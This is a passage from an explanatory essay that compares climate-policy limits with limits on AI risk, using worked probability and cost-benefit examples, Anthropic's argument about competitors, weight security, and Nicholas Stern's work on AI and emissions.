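Anthropic's argument about competitors points to a difference in how the dangers from climate change and AI add up. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so every country's cuts help. With AI, most of the danger could come from the least careful developer. Suppose one careless company creates a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and four careful ones create 0.1 percent each. The total is about 5.4 percent, and it falls only to 5.3 percent if one careful company stops. If each of the five companies created a 1 percent chance instead, stopping one would reduce the total from 4.9 to 3.9 percent.

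On the other hand, few companies can build the most advanced models, so a regulator would have to watch only a handful of developers, while climate policy has to reach power stations, farms and cars in more than 190 countries. That should make a common limit easier to enforce, if the governments concerned agree to one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic should, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

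AI also changes much faster than the climate. The planet warms by two or three tenths of a degree a decade, so a government can see a temperature limit coming many years ahead. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and one of its models reached "Critical" by September. OpenAI learned how capable Astra was only after training it. A limit on AI therefore needs a margin, with safeguards ready well before anyone expects to need them.

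Some AI decisions are easier to reverse than emissions. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, whereas removing carbon dioxide from the air is expensive. But if thieves copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the company can't recall the copies. Anthropic recommends that the most capable models have security that could stop well-resourced states from stealing the weights, but it no longer promises to achieve this alone. In Stern's terms, it is unclear whether the industry has an affordable way to stay below the limit.

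The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to wait if waiting brings better information. Suppose a new system's benefits are worth 100, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 5,000, and the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 or 5 percent. The average chance is 2.55 percent, so launching now has an expected value of 100 − 127.5, or −27.5. Never launching is worth zero. If waiting a year reduces the benefits to 95 but reveals the true probability, the developer can launch only in the safer case, where the expected loss from catastrophe is 5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × (95 − 5), or 45.

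A temporary limit is the best choice in this example, but only because the developer learns something during the year. Waiting has an extra drawback in climate policy, since emissions continue to build up while scientists learn. A pause in AI development would avoid that problem if every developer joined it, but if only one did, the others would continue their work.

Climate limits usually sacrifice fewer benefits than AI limits, because people want electricity and transport, not carbon dioxide, and can increasingly get them without emitting it. In AI, the same ability is often both dangerous and useful. The skill that lets Astra attack a browser also lets defenders find and repair the flaw. OpenAI's restricted release is an attempt to keep that benefit, but the company expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work too. A ban on the capability would be simpler to enforce but would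 take more away from defenders.

### Cost-benefit analysis below the limit

Many industries combine a limit with cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues describe a system that began in British safety law. Operators may not run a risk above an upper threshold, however much it would cost to reduce. Between that threshold and a lower one, they must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

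Suppose an AI developer is already below the upper threshold, and a further safeguard would cost $50 million a year. The safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, saving an average of 0.9 lives a year. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $9 million a year. A regulator might decide that a cost more than five times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, in which case the developer could decline this safeguard. If the attack would instead kill 100,000 people, the benefit is $900 million a year and the developer should clearly buy the safeguard.

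The probabilities in this calculation are as doubtful as before, but less depends on them, because the upper threshold still applies if the estimate is wrong. The calculation also helps a company divide its effort among risks. Without a common measure such as expected deaths, the company could spend heavily on preventing cyberattacks and neglect a larger danger from biological weapons.

A developer has a motive to overestimate a new model's benefits and underestimate its dangers, because it receives the revenue while most of the people at risk are outsiders. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators might therefore have to make their own estimates. Shipping regulators borrowed an acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation and used companies' revenue to represent the benefits. AI regulators would need a better measure of benefit, because revenue would miss much of the value of a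 scientific discovery.

### Stern's own work on AI

Stern's known work on AI concerns its effect on the climate. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much AI could reduce emissions from power, food and transport. The Grantham Research Institute's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports the estimate as 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035, more than the emissions added by the electricity that AI and data centres use.

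Stern has also compared climate action and AI as sources of prosperity, and Bloomberg headlined its report *This Century’s Growth Story Is Climate Action More Than AI, Stern Says* (2026). In an interview with Mishra (2026), *India should make data centres expand clean power supply*, he said he wanted the growth of data centres to bring more clean electricity.

The anniversary article in Prospect likewise presents AI as a tool for designing batteries, improving cities and tracking species loss. It also says some climate catastrophes would be so severe that expressing them as a percentage of GDP "seems spurious". This argument could also apply to human extinction, but the article does not extend it to AI.
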